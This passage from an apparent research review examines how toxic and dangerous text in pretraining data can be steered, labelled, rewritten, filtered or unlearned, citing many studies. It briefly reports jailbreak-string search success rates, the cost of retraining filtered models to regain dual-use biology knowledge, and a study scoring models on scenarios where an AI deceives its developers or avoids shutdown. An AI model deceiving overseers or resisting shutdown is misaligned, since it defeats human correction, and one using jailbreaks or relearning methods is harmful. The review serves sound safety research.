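Strong steering damages the model. With 10% 4chan text, it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, or perplexity from about 14 to 25. It is fairer to compare models with similar loss. The C4 model under strong steering (loss 2.88) scored 19.8 on ToxiGen and 13.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 4chan model under medium steering (loss 2.85) scored 8.2 and 14.3. The advantage of the 4chan text therefore remained on ToxiGen but vanished on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, and if they used the same probes for steering, that might explain why steering helped more on that test. This objection does not apply to DPO, which gave the 4chan model a large advantage on both tests.

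They also ran an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the strings worked on about 80% of requests for both models. With strong steering, they worked on 46% of requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With only 200 requests, that gap could be due to chance.

The two corpora also don't show clearly what a developer should do with ordinary web text. C4 had already been through a word-list filter but still contains some toxic text, so the experiment compares a little toxic text with a lot of it, not filtered data with unfiltered data. Because 4chan has a distinctive style, a model could learn a clean direction for "writes like 4chan", which steering could then turn off, without learning much about the scattered and varied abuse found elsewhere. All the scores come from Perspective, so human ratings would help settle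 whether the output actually became less toxic.

Like output screening, steering protects only while someone applies it. Without it, the model with 4chan text is the more toxic one.

### Labelling toxic text

Developers can also keep toxic text but label it, so that the model learns to tell it apart from other text and can later be prompted to avoid it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five training objectives and found that conditional training, a simple form of labelling, gave the best trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability.

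As *Aligning language models with human preferences* explains, conditional training splits documents into sentences or lines and scores each one. It puts a special "good" token before those that reach a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The model learns to predict text given the token before it. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" token and, for toxicity, sets the probability of generating either token to zero so that the model can't switch. The tokens work like the source tags in CTRL, except that they describe the quality of the text.

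Conditional training matched ordinary pretraining on other tasks. It also satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback, which Korbak and colleagues describe as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it. But their models had only around 100 million parameters.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested plain English labels on larger models. They split the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They added an instruction such as "This is a toxic post" to most samples scoring 0.5 or more, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" to most scoring below 0.1. They left the samples in between unlabeled, along with a tenth of those at each end, so that the model would also learn to handle text without labels. For comparison,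 they trained other models after replacing all samples that scored 0.5 or more with harmless ones.

Across four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, filtering lowered toxicity probability by an average of 17%, and labelling lowered it by an average of 61% when the non-toxic instruction preceded each prompt. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 20% for filtering and 70% for labelling. Accuracy on five general language tasks hardly changed. A variant of labelling that used a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", instead of an instruction lowered toxicity probability by 54%.

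The comparison overstates the advantage of labelling over filtering, because the filter removed only 4% of the samples, while the non-toxic instruction appeared only on very mild text. A model that follows this instruction imitates text about as mild as what remains after a very strict filter. When Welbl and colleagues removed everything with a toxicity score above 0.1 from C4, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts also fell by more than half. Labelling may therefore reduce toxicity about as much as strict filtering, with the advantage that the model can still learn from the text such a filter would remove.

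Most of this benefit disappeared when the instruction was missing from the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues also point out that anyone who uses the toxic instruction instead will get toxic text. Training with the same kind of instructions helped less in experiments by Li and colleagues, where it lowered a model's score from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The IF-Guide method of Coalson and colleagues needs no instruction, because it penalises toxic tokens during training.

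Prabhumoye and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that a model must train on very toxic text to recognise it. The models trained on filtered data were 2.5% better than the unfiltered ones at detecting offensive text, and slightly better than the labelled models. When the researchers removed toxic documents without replacing them, detection became 8% worse. That test used a single small model and removed only 2.5% of the documents, so the drop may be partly chance. But the result raises the possibility that earlier researchers blamed missing toxic text for losses that had other causes. The filter also kept everything that scored below 0.5, which probably included many milder insults for the models to learn from.

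### Rewriting it

A developer can rewrite harmful text instead of labelling it, keeping its information but changing how it is presented. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages with harm grades of 1 to 3, on their scale of 0 to 5, as lessons, podcasts and other explanatory formats. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. For grades 4 and 5, they generated dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles on ethics, which they call moral education.

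They added these changes one at a time and tested each model after safety training and a little mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All grades, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Grade 0 only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 23.0% |
| Warning tags added, with screened generation | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less robust. The rewritten pages and the refusals account for most of the improvement from changing the text. (The paper's text gives 20.0% for the moral education step, but its charts show 23.0%.)

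The last step combines labelling with a new way of generating text. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, so the model learned to predict the token where text was likely to be unsafe. During generation, the system considers several possible continuations. At each step it checks how probable the warning token would be next in each one, discards the half where it is most probable, and keeps the most likely continuation from the rest. The user doesn't have to supply an instruction, but the developer has to use this method of generation. The warning token also had to be introduced during pretraining. When the researchers introduced it only in fine-tuning, the model still answered about 30% of harmful requests.

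Before the mathematics training, the models differed little. The one trained on unchanged data answered 1.6% of harmful requests, and the one trained on the new texts answered 0.7%. The main benefit of the new texts was that the model kept more of its safety training after the mathematics training.

Most of the gain came from text *about* harm, which the researchers had rewritten or turned into refusals, so these results don't support leaving raw abuse in the data. They also don't show which step is necessary, because each step added to the previous ones and no model received the refusals alone.

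Two other projects rewrote toxic language itself. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) rewrote 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages to make them less toxic while trying to keep any useful facts. The rewritten messages received lower toxicity scores from Perspective than ordinary conversations generated by a language model, but those scores don't measure how many of the facts were kept.

Shao and colleagues use a more elaborate method to rewrite hate speech. They first fine-tune a small model on hate speech. While a larger model rewrites a hateful text, the system compares the two models' predictions and lowers the scores of the tokens that the small model favours most. When the predictions differ more, the system lowers the scores of more tokens and lowers them further. It repeats the rewriting several times and picks the version that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

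GPT2-XL had a toxicity probability of 0.54 before training on the rewritten text and 0.18 after. (The paper's abstract gives the starting point as 0.42, which matches the score of two rival methods.) In a simpler version of the experiment, asking a model to rewrite the text lowered the probability only to 0.48, while adding the comparison with the hateful model lowered it to 0.26. So asking a model to tone down abusive text may leave in much of what makes models toxic.

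Training also made GPT2-XL's output more repetitive, reducing the share of distinct word pairs from 0.43 to 0.22, and raised the perplexity of Llama 2's output from 7.5 to 18.4. Shao and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to score the models, which may exaggerate the improvement. They also did not compare rewriting with deletion. Trhlik and colleagues did, and found that deletion reduced bias more but rewriting slightly improved general performance.

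### When in training to add safety text

Even if the rewritten pages and refusals help, a developer still has to decide when to train the model on them. Sam and colleagues trained their models on 600 billion tokens, switching from safe web text to a mixture that included the safety texts after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

With ordinary sampling, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, both right after pretraining and after safety training. After further training on mathematics, switching at 20% worked best. But when the system used the warning tokens to screen its output, including the safety texts from the start worked best. The researchers suggest that a model may need to grasp language in general before it can learn much from safety texts, and that the warning tokens become more reliable the longer the model trains with them.

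An earlier switch also means more safety text, so the experiment changes timing and amount together. Sam and colleagues note that more safety text did not always give a safer model, which suggests that timing itself matters. On a trivia test, the model that had the new texts from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model that never had them. The rewritten pages may have preserved facts that filtering removed from the safe-only data, though the new texts could also have helped in other ways.

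In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied only the end of pretraining. They made six copies of a billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text, then gave all six the same post-training. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, along with criticism of them.

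After supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO, which rewarded helpful answers, then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. A copy trained on general writing about how AI should behave got no consistent protection against this drop, even though that writing contained more explicit refusals. This fits the idea that training on text that describes and criticizes specific harms teaches a model something that general principles do not.

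The safety text had to come last, because most of the protection disappeared when ordinary web text followed it. This doesn't contradict Sam and colleagues' results. Their models stayed on the new mixture after switching to it, so in both studies the better-protected models were still training on safety text when pretraining ended.

The protection also shrank the more training the model had already had. The same 500 million tokens of safety text gave about 9 points of protection on the early model, 3 points after 504 billion tokens of training, and 0.5 after 4 trillion. Commercial models would probably need much more safety text for the same effect. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the copies' answers were. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the models wrote less toxic text.

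### Large models and low-quality text

Another reason to keep toxic text is that large models may learn something useful from almost any text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions. They used a small sample of 670 million tokens so that they had enough compute to train models on it many times over. Models with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. But with 330 million parameters or more, and enough passes through the data, models trained on the raw text had the lowest loss.

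Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved large models' predictions, probably because a scrambled page still shows which words belong to the same subject. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process good and bad text in separate parts, while a small one has to use the same parts for both. They prove this for a simple linear model learning several tasks with entirely distinct inputs. With enough capacity, the model can learn each task as well as if it were learning only that one.

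They estimate that, for the whole of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text would outperform training on filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. Below that level, filtering for quality should still help.

This finding weakens one argument for filtering, that low-quality text makes a model less capable. It provides little evidence on whether toxic text makes a model toxic, because the filters judged text by criteria such as language, repetition and overall quality, and the test measured how well a model predicts educational and ordinary web pages. A model could predict those pages well and still continue a hostile prompt with an insult.

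Mohri and colleagues also expect some text to do harm at any scale. If enough pages say that the capital of France is Copenhagen, a model will learn the wrong answer, because those pages change what should follow "The capital of France is". Insults that follow ordinary openings have the same effect. Abuse confined to recognisable forums is different, since a large model could learn to keep it separate. The finding therefore gives some reason to think that a large model could be trained on 4chan without writing like it elsewhere, but less reason to think that it could keep abuse separate when it is scattered across ordinary web pages.

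### An experiment that could settle it

The disagreement is about what happens after post-training, but most filtering studies stop at the base model. The 4chan study includes post-training, but it added toxic text instead of removing it. A direct test would start with an ordinary web corpus and train several versions of a model on the same number of tokens. One version would be trained on the unchanged corpus. Another would be trained with the toxic text replaced by harmless text on the same subjects, and others with it labelled or rewritten. One more would get extra toxic text from many sites, to check whether the 4chan results are specific to that site.

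The researchers would then apply the same fine-tuning, DPO and steering to every version, adjusting the steering strength so that each had the same loss on ordinary text. People would judge the output, and so would a classifier that had not been used to choose the data. The researchers would then train each model a little further on harmless material and test it again, because a model that becomes toxic after a small update is of limited use.

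If the version without toxic text were still the least toxic, the 4chan result would seem specific to extreme data, and developers would have little reason to keep raw abuse. If the unchanged version were less toxic, filtering would be removing something that post-training needs. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether entanglement is the reason. A larger model has more dimensions to keep concepts apart, so the benefit of extra toxic text should shrink as models grow. *Deep Ignorance* found a different pattern when filtering out dangerous biological knowledge, so the answer for toxicity may not hold for other kinds of harmful text.

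## Why filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against toxic behaviour

Filtering toxic text out of a corpus makes a model less toxic, but the model can still write insults. Filtering out a technical subject can leave a model answering questions about it little better than chance. One proposed explanation distinguishes knowledge of particular facts, such as the steps of a laboratory technique, from a propensity to behave in some way, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. A model can know a dangerous procedure and decline to describe it, and it needs no special knowledge to insult a reader.

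### Deep Ignorance

The main evidence on knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance*, for which researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to prevent the models from learning dual-use biology, which is useful both for medicine and for making weapons. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the main corpus. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens to a classifier, which restored about half of them. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

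The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while guessing scores 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a cloze version, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one. On the cloze version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. However, the researchers had stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard test, so there was not much knowledge to remove.

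The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text and preserves them on harmless text. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well, though circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions and filtering on cloze questions. When the researchers trained the models further on the removed subject, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

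Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied information at once. Missing knowledge may therefore be only a minor obstacle for a model with a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody has properly tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at searching for information about it, as human novices are.

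### How long the ignorance lasts

Other experiments give very different figures for how much further training restores filtered knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from the Wikipedia articles used to train a small model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medicine from educational web pages. Both papers compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction.

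| Study | Model size | Subject removed | Measure of recovery | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after a post-training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | Test questions | Up to 305 million | Less than a tenth as many |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on biology articles | 85 to 92 million | 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.15 million |

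The filtered model in *DETER* caught up with an unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. (The RMU figure in that row is for a model that was also filtered, so it shows how little RMU added.) The measure may explain part of the gap. Loss on medical papers can fall as a model learns their style and vocabulary, which is probably easier than learning enough facts to answer questions. But Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, so the subject, the corpus and the thoroughness of the filter must matter too.

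Glarou and Jaggi made the ignorance last longer by filtering the data and also, once every 50 training steps, taking a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Recovering the knowledge then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and general performance hardly changed. Coalson and colleagues' IF-Guide, which trains a model against selected toxic tokens, also worked much better than deletion.

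The missing information may not fully explain the durability in *Deep Ignorance* either. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested its models in short training runs and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse without any change in what either model had learned.

Training on even 300 million tokens costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers reply that the data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

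### Weapons information and single tokens

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction because guessing scores 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even without filtering, the model had little harmful knowledge. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. When the researchers had a much more expensive model double-check the flagged documents, the filter no longer reduced harmful knowledge, although that model had been the best at sorting artificial examples. They did not test how quickly further training would restore what the filter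 had removed.

Dangerous passages often appear inside useful documents, so a filter that deletes whole documents loses a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to decide whether to flag it. In one version, flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaces them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

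Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest model trained with the stricter kind did only as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The differences in loss are less dramatic than these ratios. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, using 1/7,000 of the compute would raise loss by about 56%, and using 1/30 would raise it by about 19%. Even so, models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

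Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to know about something bad to learn to refuse it. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with the stricter version refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

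Their explanation is that a model can recognise a subject missing from its training data by the unfamiliar words. This doesn't work for toxicity, because most of the words in an insult also occur in harmless text, so the model has to judge how someone is using them. Consistent with this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

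### Putting the knowledge where it can be removed

Filtering requires a separate training run for each version of a model. Some researchers instead train on everything but confine a dangerous subject to one part of the network, which they can switch off. Shilov and colleagues set aside a few of the model's internal units for biology. Text labelled as biology changes only those units, text labelled as harmless trains the model with them switched off, and text with uncertain labels can change the whole model. After training, they set the reserved units to zero.

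Labelling mistakes do less damage with this method than with filtering. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it, whereas with this method the article mostly changes the units that already specialise in biology. Restoring the removed knowledge took 92 million tokens, as many as with strict filtering. However, the method slowed general learning by about 6%.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, so that one training run could replace five. With a module switched off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small elsewhere.

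Knowledge is harder to confine to one part of a model that has already been trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied only the rule of Shilov and colleagues to a pretrained model, which still scored 68.4% on the WMDP test after the researchers cut out the reserved part. The rule controls where new learning goes but does not move what the model already knows. All these experiments confined knowledge of particular subjects. A hostile tone can occur in text on any subject, so it may not collect in one place as neatly.

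### The conjecture and its premises

The results of *Deep Ignorance* seemed to conflict with those of *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan study, in which models trained on less harmful text were sometimes easier to attack or harder to detoxify. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers suggest that both patterns are real but apply to different targets. They call this a speculation. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

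1. Dangerous technical knowledge is precise, so a model cannot guess it.
2. It comes from a small subset of the training documents.
3. A model trained without those documents will therefore lack it.
4. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests need no precise knowledge, so a model can produce them from ordinary language.
5. Filtering therefore cannot reliably prevent them, and may even remove examples that help a model learn to avoid them.

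A model is much less likely to produce a correct dangerous procedure by chance than an insult. Suppose a procedure has four steps with ten plausible choices at each. A model guessing at random will get all four right about once in 10,000 attempts, and has about a 1 in 400 chance of succeeding at least once in 25. If 1 in 100 plausible continuations of a prompt is insulting, the chance of at least one insult in 25 attempts is about 22%. Some of the difference between the two kinds of study comes from how they score outputs, since a test of knowledge usually accepts only one answer while a toxicity test counts anything rude.

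The claim that the knowledge comes from few documents has less support. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a twelfth of the corpus. Shilov and colleagues note that when the project's classifier was set to catch 98% of its targets, only 44% of what it flagged was correct. The experiment shows that removing a broad area of biology works, but not that the knowledge came from a few dangerous papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Still, removing a similar share of text has much less effect on toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 14% of C4, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell by only a sixth.

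To test the claims about behaviour, *Deep Ignorance* used models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose filters targeted harmful text in general. Filtering did not consistently make these models more resistant to further training, and prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour could still make the filtered models behave badly. This fits the conjecture, but the two papers' models also differ in size, training data, filters and post-training. Text graded as generally harmful includes both abuse and practical advice on wrongdoing, so the comparison does not isolate propensity either.

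In its strongest form, the conjecture is too pessimistic about toxicity. Heavy filtering of C4 cut toxic output by half or more, which would be hard to explain if ordinary language were all that mattered. More plausibly, filtering makes toxic behaviour less common but does not eliminate it, because other text can sustain some of it. Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. measured how toxic their filtered models were, but not how quickly further training on abuse would make them worse, so their results do not show whether the reduction would last.

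### What the 2026 experiments add

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the conjecture on a propensity. It used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as its baseline. The researchers asked how an AI assistant would act in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable option and one misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They then trained a new model without most text about AI. This removed 9.3% of the corpus, slightly more than the biology filter had.

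| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly changed the model's propensity to misbehave, but adding examples of good behaviour, which made up about 1% of the training data, changed it far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Each scenario offers two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore partly reflect random choice rather than a learned tendency to misbehave.

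Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra examples of AI misbehaviour. It made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model on the main questions before post-training, and fewer afterwards. Li and colleagues saw the same reversal when they added 4chan text. These results give some support to the view that bad examples can make a propensity easier to correct. In Tice and colleagues' study, however, the model trained on good examples was still the least misaligned after post-training.

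In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators can produce harmful output without harmful training examples. They trained the same model on datasets in which 0% to 9.6% of the images were unsafe, then gave it mostly prompts designed to elicit violence, nudity, hate and similar content. The share of unsafe output was 26.4% with 9.6% unsafe training images and still 16.6% with none. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the share only to 13.6%.

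They attribute much of the remainder to the model combining harmless elements into something unsafe. The component that interprets the prompts had been trained separately, so it could also have brought in harmful associations. Replacing it with a safer one lowered the figure for unsafe images to 9.6%. A picture of a weapon differs from an insult, but the result makes it more plausible that a text model could also assemble abuse from harmless parts.

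*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes pretraining data as a powerful way to control both capabilities and propensities. These results are compatible with that claim if "data" includes text that developers add as well as text they remove. But none of the 2026 experiments removes both a set of facts and a behaviour from the same corpus and compares how completely each disappears and how quickly it returns.

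### Where the distinction blurs

Some abusive behaviour depends on knowledge. To use a rare slur or a coded hate term as a hostile community uses it, a model must have seen the term or been given an explanation of it. If the conjecture is right, removing every document that contains the term should work about as well as removing a technical fact. The model could still be abusive in other words, or learn the missing term from a prompt, as the *Deep Ignorance* models did with biology. Coded terms are also hard to filter, because people choose them to look harmless. If a term is also an everyday word, a developer cannot remove every document that contains it, and a classifier has to distinguish the hateful uses from the ordinary ones.

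Extremist talking points combine claims with an attitude. To repeat a conspiracy theory, a model needs to know its names and supposed events, but it can learn these from news reports and debunkings. Pages that discuss hate far outnumber pages that promote it, so a filter that removes only the propaganda probably leaves most of the claims in the data. A filter that removes the whole subject also removes the rebuttals. The attitude, hostility towards the group the theory blames, is a propensity that the model could have learned from unrelated text.

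Technical knowledge can also be easier to reconstruct than the conjecture assumes. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A model might likewise infer a dangerous conclusion from textbooks that pass the filter, even if no remaining document states it.

Models can still learn a fair amount about a subject that was filtered out of their training data. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than from ordinary text. They trained some models without any viral proteins and then tested how well those models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. The filtered models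 must have learned something useful about viral proteins from non-viral ones.

In the experiments so far, filtering out a subject has generally had a larger effect on larger models, because without the filter they learn more from the text it would have removed. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful supplied in a prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

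## What it would mean to unlearn toxic data after training

The remaining premise of the argument for removal is that, after training a model, developers can also erase what it learned from toxic text. Researchers use "unlearning" for methods with different goals, and a method can achieve one goal but not another.

### Exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and suppression

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strictest definition of unlearning. A developer has a model trained on a dataset D and wants to erase the effect of a forget set F, leaving the retain set D∖F. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch on the retain set would. By this definition, unlearning toxic documents means matching a model that was never trained on them,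 even if that model is still toxic.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a common version, which has to hold for any set R of possible models:

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

The condition also has to hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the models apart. Suppose that models retrained without the toxic documents would, on average, answer a certain hostile prompt with an insult 5% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the unlearned model would have to do so between about 4.5% and 5.5% of the time, so a model that never answered with an insult would fail the condition.

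Suppression, such as screening a model's outputs or fine-tuning it to prefer polite answers, makes unwanted output less likely without trying to match a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that most unlearning methods for generative models are forms of suppression and resemble ordinary alignment training. Yoon and colleagues would stop calling them unlearning, though they agree that suppression is often enough when the aim is only to control what users see.

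### Why exact unlearning is expensive

The simplest way to unlearn exactly is to retrain the model without the forget set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. Retraining takes less compute if the toxic text entered only during fine-tuning, because the developer can return to a copy saved before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning without that text. Toxic web text is usually present from the start of pretraining, so there is no earlier copy to return to.

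Another approach is to split the training data into separate parts, called shards, train a model on each, and combine the models' predictions. To delete a document, the developer only has to retrain the model whose shard contained it. With 100 equal shards, that takes about 1% of the computation used in the original training. But *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) notes that storing many models is expensive.

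Sharding saves little retraining when the forget set is spread across the whole corpus. C4 has about 2 million toxic documents among 366 million. If a developer divided the corpus at random into 100 shards, each shard would contain about 20,000 toxic documents, and all 100 models would need retraining. Averaging one toxic document per shard would take 2 million shards of about 180 documents each, which is far too little text to learn a language from. The developer could instead put all the toxic documents in a few shards, but that requires finding them before training, and it would then be simpler to leave them out.

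Sharding also has to be part of the original training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives Llama 3 405B as an example of a model that developers cannot convert to a sharded one after training.

### Erasing the data is not the same as erasing the behaviour

If a developer could find every toxic document and unlearn them all perfectly, the result would be the same model that filtering would have produced, and filtered models still write toxic text. The most strictly filtered model of Welbl and colleagues produced a toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts, although its filter removed far more than the toxic documents. Exact unlearning of the same documents could not have lowered that rate.

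A model can complete a text word for word even if that text was removed from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) collected passages that a model could complete verbatim, removed all training sequences that shared a run of words with them, and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete some of the passages, either because near-copies had escaped the filter or because the text was easy to predict. A habit such as insulting people does not depend on any particular wording, so it should survive data removal even more easily.

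Which model is better can also depend on whether the goal is to erase the data or the behaviour. When Welbl and colleagues screened the outputs of their unfiltered model, it produced toxic continuations for 31% of toxic prompts, fewer than their strictly filtered model did. The screened model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants polite output, but screening does nothing to remove the toxic documents' influence.

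The two goals therefore need different tests. To check whether the data's influence is gone, researchers compare the model with a retrained one. They can also use a membership inference attack, a method for inferring from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. To check whether the behaviour is gone, they must measure toxicity on new prompts, and again after a little further training, which can bring the toxicity back. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model could pass a membership test on every document in the forget set and still have learned the same behaviour from other documents.

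They call removing particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the examples represent. (Yoon and colleagues instead use "unlearning" only for removing particular data.) Suppose a forget set contains 1,000 of C4's 2 million toxic documents. A model retrained without them would be nearly identical to the original, so untraining them correctly should change almost nothing, while unlearning toxicity would require a large change.

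Triantafillou and colleagues also define the broader goal by comparison with a retrained model. If S is the forget set and S_full contains every training example of the behaviour, unlearning should use S to produce a model that matches one trained on D∖S_full, the training data without those examples. For toxicity, this would again be the model that perfect filtering would have produced. They add that this definition only makes sense if the behaviour comes from a well-defined part of the data. It does not suit a general skill such as detecting edges in images, which a model can learn from almost any picture. Toxicity seems to fall in between, because a model learns some of it from toxic documents but can also put insults together from harmless text. A developer who wants less toxicity than filtering would give has to define the goal by the model's output instead.

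### Why toxicity makes a poor forget set

Yoon and colleagues' definition requires a precise forget set. That is easy when someone asks a company to delete their own records, but toxicity has no clear boundary. People disagree about borderline texts, and even clear cases differ in how much they matter. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, rank each text x in a forget set by the score

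ℓ(x) = log [p₁(x) / p₂(x)]

where p₁ describes how common such text is in the forget set and p₂ how common it is in the text to keep. If a kind of comment is 50 times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones, it scores about 3.9, and if it is equally common in both, it scores 0. The researchers estimate the score with a classifier that uses a language model's internal representations. They prove that, for a fixed number of deletions, removing the highest-scoring texts first is best both for moving the data away from the unwanted text and for keeping it close to the rest.

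In an experiment with newsgroup posts on different topics, Mohanty and colleagues fine-tuned a model after deleting part of the forget set. Deleting the highest-scoring 24% moved the model halfway to one fine-tuned without any of that set, while random deletion had to remove 62% to get as far. The method also did well on toxic comments, but these percentages come from the newsgroup experiment, and topics probably have clearer boundaries than toxicity. Veiled abuse that resembles ordinary conversation would get a low score and stay in the data. The researchers also acknowledge that a single score ignores differences in severity, for example between harassment and threats.

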